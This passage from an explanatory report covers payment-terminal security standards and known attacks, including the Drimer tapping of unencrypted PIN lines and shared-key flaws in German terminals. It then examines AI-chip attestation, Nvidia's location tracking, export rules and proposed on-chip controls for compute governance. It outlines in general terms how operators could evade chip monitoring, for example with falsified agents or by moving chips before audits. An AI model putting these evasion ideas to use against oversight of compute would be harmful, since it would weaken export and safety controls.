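| Card details from a magnetic strip or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

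In the earlier formula, finding the attack is part of the fixed cost F, and carrying it out is the cost per device v. A terminal therefore can't pass just because its flaw is hard to find, if exploiting it on each further terminal would be trivial. However, the points don't convert into money, and the banks' keys get a much higher score than the customers' card details.

### One terminal from the factory to retirement

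The factory puts a unique secret that no person knows in each payment terminal. The terminal must erase the secret if anyone tries to alter the terminal on its way to the merchant. Each company that handles the shipment is responsible for the terminal until the next one receives it. If a manufacturer can't protect a model in transit with tamper detection, it must be able to account for every unit's location at all times, and the recipient must inspect the shipment thoroughly.

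The terminal goes to a key-loading facility, which checks the secret to confirm that the terminal is the one the factory made and that nobody has altered it. The facility then loads the keys that will protect the florist's payments. Version 6.1 covers the terminal only up to this point. After that, the florist's bank and its agents are responsible for it, under the card brands' operating rules and a separate PCI standard for PINs.

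The bank or its payment processor now binds the terminal to the florist's merchant account in its records, so that the day's takings go to her. Unlike a phone owner who installs a banking app, she has a contract that covers the device itself.

In daily use, the terminal must test its own software at start-up and at least once every 24 hours, and it must reject firmware without a valid signature. If it breaks, the manufacturer's authorized repairers must control who resets the tamper alarm, and they must inspect the terminal afterwards. Without those controls, a dishonest repairer could open the terminal, hide a bugging device inside and switch the alarm back on.

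The manufacturer must also supply a manual on recording the terminal's whole life, including its whereabouts, repairs, loss or theft, and removal from service. But the industry has weaker control over old terminals than this suggests. Drimer and colleagues bought four online, of two widely used models, for less than $20 each.

Version 6.1 contradicts itself on whether anyone checks the manufacturer's part of these duties. One passage says nobody currently validates the information, while others say that laboratories review documents and look for evidence that the procedures are followed. Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* reports that manufacturing and supply-chain security became part of the laboratories' testing in version 5, so the first passage may be left over from an earlier version. Even so, a laboratory learns less from reviewing a shipping procedure than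 it would from following a shipment.

### A new key for every payment

A terminal may have to send a customer's PIN to her bank. If it always encrypted PINs with the same key, a thief who recorded a year of its traffic and then extracted the key could read every PIN in the recording. Derived unique key per transaction (DUKPT), one of the key-management methods the Council lists, prevents this.

DUKPT starts from a base key, which the bank or its processor guards and never puts in a terminal. The key-loading facility combines the base key with the terminal's serial number to produce an initial key, which it loads into the terminal. The terminal makes all its later keys from this one with a one-way function, a calculation that is infeasible to reverse.

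A small version with room for 15 payments shows which key each payment's key comes from. Every number from 1 to 15 is a sum of some of the numbers 8, 4, 2 and 1. For example, 13 is 8 + 4 + 1. Dropping the smallest number from the sum gives the key that a payment's key comes from. Key 13 comes from key 12 (8 + 4), key 12 from key 8, and key 8 from the initial key.

1. The terminal makes keys 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the initial key and then erases the initial key.
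2. Before it uses a key, it makes any other keys that come directly from it. At payment 12, for instance, it makes keys 13 and 14.
3. It encrypts the PIN with the key for that payment, erases the key and sends the encrypted PIN with its serial number and the payment number.
4. The bank, which has the base key, works out the same key. For payment 13, it calculates the initial key, key 8, key 12 and key 13.

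Suppose a thief steals the terminal after payment 12 and extracts its keys before the alarm erases them. He gets keys 13 and 14 and can make key 15 from key 14. To read payment 12 or anything earlier, he would have to reverse the one-way function. The older, widely used version of DUKPT works the same way, but it has 21 numbers to add up and uses at most ten at a time. That is enough for 1,048,575 payments, or about 14 years at 200 a day, and the bank never needs more than ten steps to get from the initial key to the key for any payment.

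DUKPT does not protect later payments. If the thief returns the terminal to the counter unnoticed, he can read every later PIN, so the bank has to stop accepting that serial number as soon as it learns of the theft. The base key is the most dangerous thing to lose because, as with the master secret behind the video encryption system HDCP, a thief could use it to work out the keys of every terminal that depends on it.

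The Council now gives some credit for protecting past payments in this way. Malone (2025) announced in *Just Published* that version 7 of the standard allows keys to survive tampering, provided that the terminal uses a method that keeps past messages safe and that extracting the key destroys the component that uses it.

### Approvals that lapse

A terminal's approval expires on a date that depends on which version of the standard it passed. The PCI Security Standards Council's *expiration of the approval of PCI PTS POI v3 devices* (2020) explained that an expired terminal may not withstand the latest attacks, and advised owners to replace it as soon as feasible. When approval expires, the Council moves the model to a separate list, but the terminal keeps working.

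Others decide when to stop using an expired terminal. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does use of an expired PTS device affect my PCI DSS*, the industry's general data security standard doesn't require approved terminals. Some card brands have their own rules about buying or using expired ones. Tevora, a security consultancy, adds that the Council allows expired terminals for up to five more years in payment systems that use a validated form of encryption.

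The Council has also postponed the last four expiry dates by a year each:

| Version | Original expiry | New expiry | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2020 | April 2021 | Supply problems during the pandemic |
| 4 | April 2023 | April 2024 | Global supply problems |
| 5 | April 2026 | April 2027 | Too few technicians, scarce hardware and slow upgrades |
| 6 | April 2031 | April 2032 | Overlap with version 7 |

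The PCI Security Standards Council conceded in *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) that older terminals may resist some new attacks less well. It did not believe that one more year would materially raise the risk, but it gave no figures. The bulletin shows how hard it is to enforce an expiry date when replacing the devices would disrupt everyone who relies on them. Version 5 came out in September 2016, so some of its terminals will keep their approval for more than ten years.

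Software ages faster than hardware, and version 6 sets a separate approval period for it. A terminal's firmware approval expires after three years, even if its hardware approval is still valid, so the manufacturer has to get the firmware reapproved several times during the terminal's life.

### Certified terminals that leaked PINs

Criminals were tampering with British terminals before researchers published anything about them. In 2006 the oil company Shell withdrew chip-card terminals from its UK fuel stations after a fraud that involved tampering. For some months it went back to reading magnetic strips, which are easier to copy than chips.

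Two years later, Drimer and colleagues showed how little such tampering could cost. They examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used terminals in Britain. Both had passed Visa's evaluation. A terminal could pass in several ways, for example if planting a device to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000 or take more than ten hours. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of the alternatives.

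The casings protected the banks' keys fairly well. But under the British system of the time, the terminal sent the typed PIN to the card's chip for checking over an unencrypted connection, which also carried enough card data to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card. In both terminals, an attacker could reach that connection without setting off the alarm. With the PIN and a copied card, he could withdraw cash in countries that still relied on magnetic strips and from some British machines. DUKPT would not have helped, because the data leaked before the terminal used any of the banks' keys.

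With practice, the tampering took minutes. It required a couple of hundred pounds' worth of recording equipment and some experience in digital design, according to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a set of questions and answers that Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson published with the study. The equipment cost about $400 at the time, less than a fiftieth of Visa's threshold. The researchers also carried out the attack for BBC television in a working London shop, with the consent of the shop owner and the journalist whose card they used.

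An attacker had to handle each terminal, so this was not a class break. But one altered terminal could record thousands of payments, and customers could not have seen anything wrong. The researchers also described, but had not built, an attack that bypassed the casing by intercepting data in the card slot. Version 6.1 now requires that no foreign object fit in the slot beside a card, but it still allows a terminal to pass an unencrypted PIN to the card if the PIN stays within a protected area. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could protect the connection between terminal and card.

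The industry did little in response. In November 2007 the researchers notified the terminal makers, Visa, the British payments association APACS and the intelligence agency GCHQ, which oversees product security certification in Britain. Ingenico did not answer their questions, and Visa did not acknowledge the report. APACS refused to withdraw the terminals, arguing that tampering was harder than the study suggested, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the few cases in Britain had come to light quickly. The researchers countered that defendants in two ongoing criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. A few cases could still involve thefts that large, because a small number of busy terminals can expose many cards.

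The approval process also had problems. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their terminals, which rewarded leniency, and the researchers knew of no laboratory that had lost its license. Banks described the Ingenico terminal as "evaluated" under Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking product security, but GCHQ said that this was different from "certified" and that it had never overseen the evaluation. APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report by a laboratory it would not name.

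Drimer and colleagues suggested paying $10,000 to anyone who found a flaw in an evaluated product, or $100,000 if the product had been evaluated to a higher level. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay, so they would lose money if the laboratories tested carelessly. Of more than 200 types of terminal sold in Europe, the two they examined were the first to undergo an open evaluation.

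### Many German terminals with the same key

In December 2015 the Berlin consultancy SRLabs presented a different failure. Its *Outdated payment protocols expose customers and merchants* (2015) examined two protocols, the rules terminals follow to exchange data with other machines. One connected terminals to cash registers, and 80 percent of German terminals used it, according to *Watch infosec bods swipe PINs, magstripe data from card readers live*. The other connected terminals to payment processors over the internet.

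In both protocols, many terminals shared the same secret key. The cash-register protocol could make a terminal disclose a customer's PIN, and a cryptographic signature was supposed to prevent misuse of that function. Some terminals' security modules leaked valid signatures, and because of the shared key, the signatures also worked against terminals with better modules. A fraudster on a shop's network could then collect PINs as well as card details.

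The protocol for payment processors didn't securely tie each terminal to its merchant's account. Suppose the florist and a kiosk owner have terminals with the same key. The key proves to the processor that a terminal belongs to the group, but the terminal identifies its merchant with a number that isn't secret. A fraudster with one terminal could therefore send the florist's number from it and pay himself refunds from her account, or print vouchers for mobile phone credit at her expense. Once he could do this to one merchant, he could do it to others with almost no extra work. If every terminal had its own key, the processor could look up the merchant from the key and ignore the number the terminal sent.

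SRLabs recommended switching off refunds and phone vouchers wherever possible until every terminal had its own key. In 2020, the Council's version 6 required each terminal to have a unique secret, but the secret is meant to identify the terminal when it arrives for key loading.

*Payment terminals allow for remote PIN capture and card cloning*, by the consultancy SRLabs, also described software flaws that let an attacker control a terminal's display and PIN pad. The attacker could steal card data, alter payments or falsely signal to a cash register that a payment had gone through. The makers could fix these flaws with updates, often remotely, but they could not fix the unprotected connection in the British terminals this way.

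### A merchant's phone as the terminal

Merchants can now take card payments on ordinary phones. These phones have no casing that erases keys when someone opens it, and merchants can install any app on them. The Council addresses this with PCI MPoC (Mobile Payments on COTS, or commercial off-the-shelf devices), which allows an app to accept both contactless cards and PINs on the same phone.

Keysight, a company that sells certification services, says MPoC relies on attestation and monitoring because the phone gives no hardware-backed guarantee. A server keeps checking whether each phone is safe enough to process a payment. The PCI Security Standards Council had already used this approach for contactless payments without a PIN. Its *Contactless Payments on COTS (CPoC) Security and Test Requirements* (2019) had separate tests for attestation of the phone and of the payment app, the same distinction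 that a bank has to make when a customer signs in.

MPoC also tests how well the app itself resists attack. According to Zimperium, which sells security software for such apps, the Council's earlier phone standards had no comparable thresholds. A laboratory can approve the monitoring service as a separate product from the software on the phone.

Under this arrangement, someone who finds a flaw in a popular phone might reach many merchants without touching their devices, whereas the British attack required work on every terminal. But a monitoring service can refuse payments from that phone model the same day, while replacing a faulty terminal takes a technician's visit. The service can act only on what it detects, and the Android phones whose start-up flaws make them report altered software as genuine could mislead it too, unless it has other evidence.

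By 2026 there was little public evidence of how well this works. When the PCI Security Standards Council announced version 1.1 of MPoC, it listed changes to the rules, including clearer requirements for detecting and responding to compromised phones, but reported no fraud rates. It later issued guidance to help laboratories and developers interpret the requirements consistently. Keysight, which sells help with evaluations, says they frequently run into trouble over attestation and monitoring. It has an interest in saying so, but the Council's clarifications suggest that developers did find this part difficult. None of this shows whether criminals have found phones easier to exploit than terminals.

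### What keeps the losses down

In an example with invented figures, an altered terminal reads 100 cards a day, and thieves withdraw £300 with each copied card. The thieves take £900,000 if nobody notices for 30 days, and £90,000 if the banks find the terminal after three days. Even £90,000 is several times the $25,000 in Visa's test, so a terminal that met the test would still be worth attacking. If the banks refuse copied cards, the thieves take nothing, however weak the casing is.

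Britain's banks could have made copied cards much less useful by storing different security data on the chip from that on the magnetic strip. Visa had proposed this in 2002, but some banks still hadn't done it in February 2008. Cards that could encrypt the PIN would have helped too. Drimer and colleagues estimated that cheaper cards saved the banks perhaps $1 each on 70 million accounts. That was about £35 million, roughly half of what counterfeit cards cost in the first six months of 2007. Better cards would have prevented only part of that fraud, however.

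Fraud monitoring can find an altered terminal without examining it. Suppose 40 of a bank's customers report strange withdrawals in one month, and 30 of them had paid at a fuel station that normally serves one in 200 of the bank's customers. By chance, the bank would expect none or one of the 40 to have paid there. This method works because customers read their statements and complain. Nobody receives a statement when an AI chip does work for the wrong customer, so a regulator would need another source of warnings.

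Liability helps only if it falls on someone who can improve the device. British customers, who bore the loss when a thief used the correct PIN, had no influence over which terminal a shop used. Most merchants took whatever terminal their bank supplied. Drimer and colleagues called this a moral hazard, meaning that those who chose the security did not bear the full cost when it failed. Shell, as a large merchant, had more power than a small shop. After Shell withdrew its Trintech terminals, Trintech sold its terminal business to Verifone. Mergers then left Ingenico and Verifone with most of the market, so later customers had less choice.

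Published sources don't show exactly how much each of these defenses contributed. The hardware helped mainly by keeping attackers from extracting the banks' keys, and it forced them to tamper with British terminals one at a time. Where terminals shared a key, as in Germany, that advantage largely disappeared. Limits on refunds, refusal of copied cards and quick detection had more effect than the hardware on how much a successful attack was worth. The casing also doesn't stop a relay attack, which uses the genuine card.

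The merchant's contract lets a bank withhold payments and close the account of a merchant it suspects, which no phone maker can do to a phone's owner. But this threat deters only merchants who want to stay in business under their own names. Drimer and colleagues observed that criminals can easily set up fake merchant accounts. Account binding can't expose these accounts, just as it can't expose a bank customer who enrolled with a forged identity card.

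## What AI chips can prove about themselves today

Nvidia's data-center chips can already sign attestations. According to the abstract of a talk at CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, the feature grew out of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and code hidden while a chip works on them. For example, a hospital could rent chips from a cloud company without letting the company read its patients' records. The hospital wants an accurate attestation and checks it before sending any data. A regulator checking those chips would be in a weaker position, because the cloud company and its customer might both want to mislead the regulator.

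### From the chip's key to a pass or a fail

Nvidia now uses the same technology in Fleet Intelligence, a free service with which owners, operators and cloud customers can monitor their chips. The check works like this, going by the post in which Nvidia introduced the service:

1. Each chip comes with certificates that lead to Nvidia's root of trust, and with a private key that signs its attestations.
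2. A small program on the server, called an agent, asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and settings while it is running.
3. The chip signs the measurements.
4. The agent sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which is the verifier.
5. That service compares them with the values that Nvidia recorded when it built the chip's start-up firmware. Nvidia calls these records Reference Integrity Manifests.
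6. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard. The check runs every day and whenever the operator asks for it.

Nvidia also runs a service that reports the status of certificates (Newsom 2026, *NVIDIA Attestation*, a summary of the company's documentation). It serves the same purpose as Google's revocation list for phones.

If someone installs altered firmware on 40 of an operator's 5,000 chips, the altered code produces different measurements, and those 40 chips fail the next daily check. If someone alters the firmware and restores it between two checks, the service might never detect the change.

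A regulator would want to know how Nvidia's factories create and record the private keys, since careless handling at this stage leaked some of the Android keys. Nvidia doesn't describe this process in its post.

Nvidia makes the chip, issues its certificates, decides which measurements are correct and runs the verifier. Google has a similar position with phones, but a bank that distrusts Google's verdict can read the phone's hardware attestation directly. A regulator who relied on Nvidia's pass-or-fail result would be trusting Nvidia at every step, and a chip running flawed firmware would still pass if Nvidia had approved that firmware.

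The chip is also only one part of a server. The original Xbox and the personal computers with Trusted Platform Modules failed because an attacker could interfere with the parts around a component that itself worked properly. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the protected environment on a server's main processor together with the Nvidia chips attached to it, so a customer can refuse a genuine chip in a server that fails the check. This is harder for the newest systems, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills a rack. The talk at CC Summit said it was a challenge to attest the rack's dozens of AI chips, processors and switches as a single system.

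Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only for the last two. A data center full of H100s, which are Hopper chips, could therefore appear on its dashboard with temperatures and error reports but without signed evidence that the chips' firmware was unaltered. The H100 can attest through Intel's service instead.

### What a passing chip leaves unproved

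Suppose a cloud company rents 1,000 Blackwell chips to a shell company with forged ownership papers. The chips are genuine and their firmware is unmodified, so they pass attestation every day. The attestation doesn't show who the customer is, what job is running or how much computation it uses.

Fleet Intelligence does collect some evidence about the amount of computation, since it reports how busy each chip is. If the 1,000 chips were busy 90 percent of the time for 30 days, they did 648,000 chip-hours of work. But Nvidia describes signatures only for the integrity check. The usage figures come from the agent, which runs on the operator's own server, a weakness it shares with SafetyNet. Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects, and an operator who wanted to hide a training run could write a modified version that reported idle chips. The talk abstract mentions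 "out-of-band" attestation, which normally means collecting evidence through a channel separate from the server's main software. This could make such tampering harder.

The H100 has internal counters for operations, memory accesses, power and data traffic between chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to measure computation but the weakest against an operator who cheats. Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

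A verifier could also infer a job's purpose from its pattern of power and network use. In one line of research that Ansari cites, software recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But if a computing center runs 2,000 jobs, of which 100 train AI models, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 training jobs and 95 others, so half of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise their jobs, and it does worse when they split training among several providers.

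Power meters are cruder, because other computing work can draw as much power as AI training. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, and a climate simulation could draw as much. Ansari found no published study of how often someone relying on power readings would mistake other work for AI training.

He rates each of these methods by how close it is to use:

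| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Recognizing jobs by their patterns | Whether a job trains an AI model | Deployable now with cooperative operators; needs engineering work to resist evasion |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable now for rough estimates; needs engineering work to single out AI |
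| KYC checks | Who the customer is and who owns it | Needs engineering work and coordination between providers |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Needs research; no working prototype |

The methods Ansari considers ready depend on an operator's cooperation or give only rough answers. The method that could produce a signed count of operations is the furthest from use.

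Trusting a pass also means assuming that nobody has opened the server and extracted the chip's key, the kind of physical attack that CNAS warned about. Petrie, who proposed scattering security circuits across each chip, had earlier suggested a quicker version that used the security hardware already in AI chips. He now says such firmware-based mechanisms may be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure, and an attestation key is one such point.

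Fleet Intelligence also can't detect chips that nobody enrolls. If an operator buys 2,000 chips, sells 200 to a smuggler and installs the agent on the rest, the dashboard shows 1,800 healthy chips. Someone has to compare that number with the sales records and find out whether the missing 200 are in a warehouse, a repair shop or another country.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could tell which country a chip was operating in. The company had first demonstrated it in private, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the tool a possible deterrent to smuggling but pointed out that customers could choose whether to install it, which a smuggler would not do.

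The software became Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the requirement particularly affects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

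Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, the company runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud. Nvidia disclosed no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia didn't give a start date or say exactly how audits would check locations, and that the number of chips covered doesn't show how well the tool would catch diversion.

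The tool estimates location from the server's own data and from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). An operator might falsify the server's data, so the delay is stronger evidence, but only if the reply comes from the chip itself. Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation on Hopper chips, so unless Nvidia has another way to recognize the chip, a quick reply may show only that some machine in the right place responded.

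Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that such location checks can place a chip within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, which lies just across a strait from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. The checks would also miss a chip that moved from an approved building to an undeclared one across town.

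Public trials, such as those by IAPS and by Tee and Happel, offer little to set beside Nvidia's claims.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require tracking. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

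Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later gave a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could track chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is hard to check, but it is more credible because Nvidia decided two and a half weeks later to impose a tracking tool on its own customers.

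The version the committee approved would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition, which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count. According to press accounts, so would sworn statements from companies or a signal that a chip sends when it connects.

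The department could therefore carry out the law without attestation. A company's sworn statement has the same weaknesses as the documents used in cloud KYC. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that CSET concluded in September that the signal was the cheapest option. It also reports MIT Technology Review's view that the signal would be the hardest to evade.

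Rehman, who says they have no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. The inspector in the earlier example, who had an 87 percent chance of finding an altered chip, would have no chance if the operator knew the date and moved the altered chips out for the day. The bill also limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, which would favor software that Nvidia already has over hardware that nobody has built.

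In June Huizenga (2026), a Republican cosponsor, offered chip-security language for the House version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It would have begun with an official assessment of possible mechanisms, including ways to tell whether someone had illegally "accessed" or diverted a chip. In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks, said that the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills would go into the Senate version.

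All three bills were in the Senate text by November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Support then grew because of a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating over alleged smuggling to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that he resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later.

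Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve including the bills in the final defense package. Her unnamed sources said the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. It was very likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

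The act would help officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter bill next year, which would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting.

### Rules on who may rent the chips

A chip can stay in its approved building and still do forbidden work for a customer abroad. The United States first tried to address this with know-your-customer (KYC) rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included a duty for US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities, and reporting duties for very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

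Export law didn't clearly fill the gap. BIS barred companies based in China from obtaining advanced chips, and in October 2023 it extended the ban to chips in other countries that were "for" such companies. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. So Chinese companies could apparently still rent access to advanced chips.

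A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts.

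The rule applies to data centers that already have their chips. Operators that were serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier must ask whether a foreign data center's customers belong to the restricted group and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Not asking doesn't protect the supplier, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

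This is KYC limited to the customer's headquarters and owners, and the evidence is the data center's own records. A chip's attestation would not help show compliance, because it contains no information about who owns the customer.

A company might get around the threshold by splitting its work among data centers. If a Chinese company rented 700 chips from each of three data centers through three subsidiaries, each data center would stay below 750, though the company would have 2,100 in all. According to National Law Review, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Whether the three count as linked may therefore depend on whether the company runs one job across them, which neither the paperwork nor the attestations would show.

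The rule's legal basis is also in question. BIS had supported a separate bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and WilmerHale sees the new rule as claiming broader powers for the agency. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now holds that renting such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier advice, which companies relied on. The AI Overwatch Act, another chip bill in the defense package, has provisions on remote access that could settle the matter. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 2027.

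None of this restores a general duty on US cloud providers to verify their customers. A foreign firm with no link to a restricted country, or an American shell company with a false owner, falls outside the new rule's main focus unless a supplier has reason to suspect such a link.

### Designs that would prove more

Two proposals would build stronger controls into the hardware. The first, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts a second processor next to the AI chip inside a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the chip, so it could count operations and enforce rules about them. Its designers recommend basing it on security designs that anyone can inspect.

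A trustworthy count of the operations a chip has performed would fill the largest gap in today's attestations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the H100's peak rate for this kind of work, would need about 317 years to reach that threshold. A thousand such chips would take 116 days. Each chip would have done only a thousandth of the work, so a verifier would still have to know which chips had worked on the same model before adding up their counts.

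Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than circuits all over the chip, but an attacker who defeated it would defeat the whole scheme. It might also slow the chip down, since all the chip's data would have to pass through it. The published work he reviewed didn't cover how large the slowdown would be.

Petrie's design avoids a single point of failure by using thousands of security blocks. Each block controls a small, essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data, and holds an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number and sends it through the chip's owner to an authorizer, which signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and lets its part of the chip run until the allowance is used up.

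The chip therefore stops by default. Petrie chose this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. A chip that was unplugged and smuggled abroad would need a new license before it would do anything.

Old licenses would be useless to an attacker. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block used two licenses a day for five years, the authorizer would issue about 36 trillion licenses. The random numbers are so long that the chance of a new one matching any of the old ones is about 1 in 10^25. The attacker also couldn't easily repeat Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One, where there was only one piece of start-up code to disturb, because he would have to disturb thousands of separate circuits that run their checks at random moments.

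This shifts the danger to the authorizer, because anyone who stole its private signing key could license every chip, and anyone who destroyed the key would shut every chip down. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in several places. Licenses would last for days so that chips could keep working during a network failure. He leaves open who should decide which chips get licenses.

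The blocks also don't provide attestation. They would let a regulator withhold a license from a chip in the wrong hands, but the regulator would need another source to learn who had the chip.

Ansari puts on-chip metering, including both proposals, in his "requires R&D" category, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. On that estimate, if the work had full backing from January 2027, the hardware would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that by about then, chip manufacturing may be spread across too many companies for governments to require the change.

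## Linking AI chips to verified cloud customers: what carries over

The owner of a phone or console can root or open it, so a verifier has most reason to doubt the owner. In a data center the provider has the chips, so a regulator has to doubt the provider, or anyone who diverts a chip before or after it arrives. Cloud customers never handle the chips they rent, so they can't open one or tap the circuit board around it, though they can lie about who they are.

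The payment terminal is the nearest precedent because a merchant is in the same position as a cloud provider. The merchant keeps a device that other people rely on and deals with customers whom the bank never meets, and the bank can close the merchant's account if it suspects wrongdoing. Card payments also divide the evidence between two devices, because the terminal identifies the merchant and the card identifies the customer. A cloud scheme can copy this by giving each customer a signing key, so that the provider can't invent an order in a real customer's name. But the regulator starts with less control than the bank, because the bank or its agents load the payment keys into a terminal, while an AI chip's key comes from the chip's maker and the provider often owns the chip outright.

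### A provider with 10,000 chips and 200 customers

Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips and 200 customers whose identities it has verified, and a regulator runs the verifier. The scheme below is an illustration, though most of its parts already exist:

1. The chip maker gives the regulator the public key of every chip that it sold to the provider. An inspector counts the chips in the building and has each one sign a challenge. The regulator then files the 10,000 keys under the provider's name.
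2. The provider checks who each customer is and who owns it. The customer creates a pair of keys, and the provider files the public key with the customer's account.
3. A drug company with account number 83 orders 50 chips for 30 days and signs the order with its private key. The provider gives the job the number 2041.
4. About every 72 minutes, the verifier sends a new random number. On each server an agent, a small program that the regulator has approved, checks the drug company's signature on the order. It then computes a fingerprint from the random number, the account number and the job number.
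5. The server's main processor signs the fingerprint together with a measurement of the agent's code. Each AI chip signs the same fingerprint together with measurements of its own firmware.
6. The verifier computes the fingerprint itself and compares the two. It also checks the signatures, the certificate chains and the revocation list, and confirms that each chip's key is among the 10,000. Then it adds a line to a log for each chip, with the time, account and job. Every line includes a fingerprint of the line before it, so nobody can alter an old line without spoiling all the later ones.
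7. At an audit, inspectors compare the log with the provider's invoices, its electricity bills and the chips in its racks.

Step 5 follows established practice. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protected environment in AMD's server processors, describes a report in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software and data that the software chose. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) calls this the standard pattern and notes that Intel's processors have a field for it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute used related techniques to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. In the pilot, a signature confirmed that the results came from an approved program.

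The 72-minute interval comes from *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which describes a network that runs customers' work on servers with untrusted owners. A server that fails a check goes offline immediately.

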